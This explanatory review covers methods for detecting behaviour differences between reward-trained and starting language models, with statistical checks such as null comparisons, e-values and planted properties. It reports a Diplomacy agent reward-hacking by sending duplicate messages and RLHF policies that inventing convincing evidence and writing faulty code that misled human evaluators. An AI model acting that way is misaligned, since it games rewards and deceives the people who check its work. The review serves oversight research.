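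The choice of excerpts, on the other hand, favours any hypothesis about a behaviour that is easy to recognize. If a hypothesis said that a behaviour increased, the late excerpt was chosen to show that behaviour, while the early excerpt was random. Suppose the behaviour appears in 10% of excerpts throughout training, so that the hypothesis is false. The late excerpt always shows it and the early one shows it 10% of the time, so a judge who believes the hypothesis will be right 95% of the time. A hypothesis can therefore pass because a judge can spot the behaviour, even if the behaviour never became more common. Yan and colleagues had separate evidence of the increase from the features' correlation with training step. They also tried drawing both excerpts at random, which hardly changed the average gain.

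The volunteers' results for single hypotheses are much less certain than the totals:

| Hypothesis | Source | Accuracy with the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Divides the map into spheres of influence more often | Grouped features | 100% |
| Becomes more hostile to Germany | Summaries | 89% |
| Talks like an emperor more often | Grouped features | 83% |
| Uses foreign languages more often | Grouped features | 20% |
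| Collapses early in the game less often | Summaries | 20% |
| Struggles less with the software for giving orders | Summaries | 0% |

The study collected 277 answers for 18 hypotheses, about 15 each. Roughly half came from the round without hypotheses, which leaves about eight per hypothesis. Someone guessing at random gets at least six out of eight right 14% of the time, so two or three of the 18 hypotheses should reach 75% by luck, and as many should fall to 25%. Five reached 75%, and six fell to 25% or below. Some hypotheses probably helped and others probably misled, but there are too few answers to tell which. Each hypothesis also had only five pairs of excerpts, so one unrepresentative pair could distort a fifth of its answers. Several pairs for the hypothesis about foreign languages, which had raised the judges' accuracy by 34 points, contained no foreign language.

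Three of the 18 hypotheses described something becoming rarer, and their accuracies were 25%, 20% and 0%. Perhaps people forgot that the behaviour was supposed to be rarer and picked the excerpt that showed it. Yan and colleagues did not test this explanation, but a describer can easily avoid the risk by always naming the model that shows more of the property.

*VERBA* (2025) uses a test that would also catch exaggeration. An evaluator receives a description of how two models differ, an input and one model's output, and has to predict the other model's output. The method scores cases where the models agree separately from cases where they differ. An exaggerated description would lead the evaluator to predict differences that don't exist, which would lower the score on cases where the models agree. In the Diplomacy test, every pair had one early and one late excerpt, so exaggeration did not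 lower the score.

### Duplicate messages and a failed run

The researchers made their most surprising discovery when they followed up on one feature by reading the games. The agent earned 0.02 points for each message it sent while players were moving their pieces, and late in training it began sending duplicate messages. It also began writing duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned nothing. A pattern search for repeated text confirmed both increases. Yan and colleagues describe this as reward hacking that spread to a similar but unrewarded action. Someone who knew only about the diary might have looked for a bonus for diary entries in the reward and found none.

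Features also gave early warning that one training run would fail to improve. Its reward stayed close to the successful run's until step 9, but one feature's activity differed between the two runs from step 6. The passages where that feature was active showed that it tracked the command for ending a phase of the game, which the model in the failing run had not learned to use properly. Once the researchers knew that, they could have monitored the problem by counting commands.

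Yan and colleagues added ten feature-based hypotheses, with example messages, to the instructions of an untrained model, and its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They report a p-value of 0.006, which would be correct for 20 games with each set of instructions, but they describe playing ten. With ten, the p-value would be about 0.06. The example messages may also have helped more than the hypotheses did.

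### When the outputs were trained to persuade

Several tools, including Hodoscope, leave the final judgment to people, partly because language models can make the same mistakes as a reward model. But reward training can also produce outputs that mislead people.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave the best-known warning. They trained models with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They then paid people to decide whether the outputs were correct, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. After training, the outputs were hardly more often correct, but people accepted more of the wrong ones:

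| Task | Source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | General reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained policies' outputs as on the starting models', so they had not become careless. The trained policies invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests that evaluators wrote. Wen and colleagues warned that developers who spot-check a few outputs could be fooled in the same way.

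In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) have since found serious problems with the training. The code cut each story so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and the reward model received none of the story, so the policy could only learn to sound right. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model in the setting with the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but they did not repeat the human study. In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, an alternative version of the critique, Wen and colleagues defended the set-up as realistic, arguing that truncation is common and human raters rarely have time to check long texts.

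The measurements still show how people judge persuasive wrong outputs, but they are now weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such outputs. The programming result is better supported. The experiment's code also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. A policy deliberately overtrained against a reward model that can't check facts may resemble the original experiment more than the corrected one.

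*Alignment Tampering* (2026) adds to the evidence that people share some of a reward model's preferences. It studied a bias that RLHF amplifies and had people choose the best and worst of four responses. Their choices were consistent with that bias.

People, like language-model judges, are better as a final check on whether a property is present than on whether it is an improvement. To judge whether an answer is well supported, a reader has to open its sources, and someone who has only the answer and three minutes should not be asked to make that judgment.

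### Checks to ask for

Held-out testing comes first because describers are often wrong when they rely on their own judgment. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models look for patterns in a model's behaviour, such as which requests it answers without hedging. They mostly studied single models rather than differences between two. Without statistical testing, between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false, depending on the method. Using half the queries for fresh tests reduced that share to around the 10% target, but the methods then found 36% fewer true patterns on average.

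A reader should also ask whether anyone repeated the test until the hypothesis passed, since a false hypothesis will eventually pass an ordinary cutoff such as D5's. Madras and colleagues avoid this problem with e-values, which measure evidence on a scale where the average is at most 1 if there is no real effect. Results from successive rounds can therefore be multiplied. They convert a p-value with the formula

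e = κ · p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that they fix in advance. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.001 becomes an e-value of 15.8, and two such rounds give 250. If there are 12 hypotheses and the target is at most 10% false, a hypothesis that passes alone needs an e-value of 12/0.1, or 120. One such round would not be enough, but two would.

If a program can count a property, the summary should include the count, which doesn't depend on a judge's reading or a short excerpt. For example, the Diplomacy records show exactly when each player lost its last territory. Comparing those dates across whole games would have tested the hypothesis about early collapse far better than showing people 250-token excerpts.

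Examples of a property should be shown with randomly chosen policy answers that lack it and starting-model answers that have it. Three answers in which the policy apologizes don't show how often it doesn't apologize, or how often the starting model does. The Diplomacy experts saw three examples with each hypothesis, which could make almost any pattern look well supported.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, provide some indirect support for this. They asked people to judge whether answers to difficult science problems were correct, and half of the answers were wrong. People rated arguments for the answer helpful more often than any other kind of explanation, and those who read such arguments accepted 58% of the wrong answers. Those who read arguments on both sides accepted 47%, and those who saw no explanation accepted 54%.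 With 25 people in each group, the gap between 58% and 47% could be due to chance.

A null comparison is necessary because a describer asked for differences will usually supply some. In the Diplomacy study, Claude was told to write 10 to 20 hypotheses, and it might well have written as many even if nothing had changed. Researchers could test this by putting the batch summaries in random order and asking again. When comparing two models, they can give the describer two sets of answers from the starting model, or swap the models' labels at random on each prompt. *Measured or Real?* (2026) shuffled labels in this way to check a method for comparing benchmark scores. At least one false difference appeared in 5% to 7% of the shuffles, close to the intended 5%.

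To measure what the describer missed, someone has to introduce a known difference. The easiest way is to take two sets of the starting model's answers and edit one, for instance by adding a closing compliment to 30% of its answers. Any other difference the describer reports is then false, so the same run also measures false positives.

### Twelve reported differences

Suppose a describer reads 100 pairs of answers, each with one answer from a reward-trained model and one from its starting model. It proposes 20 hypotheses about how the two models differ, keeps those that a judge confirms on the same 100 pairs, and reports 12 differences. When both sets of answers come from the starting model, it again proposes 20 hypotheses and reports five differences.

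Subtracting five from 12 suggests that seven of the differences are real, but this is slightly too pessimistic. In the null comparison all 20 hypotheses were false and a quarter of them passed. If r of the hypotheses about the policy are real and all of those pass, only 20 − r false ones remain, so

r + (20 − r)/4 = 12

which gives an r of about 9. This estimate is rough, because five out of 20 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from 9% to 49%. Those rates would put r at 11 or 4. Repeating the null comparison ten times would narrow the range considerably.

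The null comparison doesn't show which differences are false, so the researcher tests all 12 on 400 new pairs, and eight pass. A program can count five of the eight properties, and it confirms four. She drops the fifth, "apologizes more", because the program finds no increase in apologies. The judge had counted other polite phrases. One of the other three differences is "gives better-supported advice". She looks up the sources in randomly chosen answers and finds that many don't exist, so she changes the hypothesis to "cites more sources". She now has seven differences.

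To estimate how many differences she has missed, she plants 20 properties, one at a time, in sets of the starting model's answers. The full procedure finds 12 of them, or 60%. If real differences are equally easy to find, the seven she found suggest that about 12 exist, so she has missed about five. Since 12 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate between 36% and 81%, she could have missed as few as two or as many as 12. The higher figures are more plausible because real differences are likely to be subtler than planted ones.
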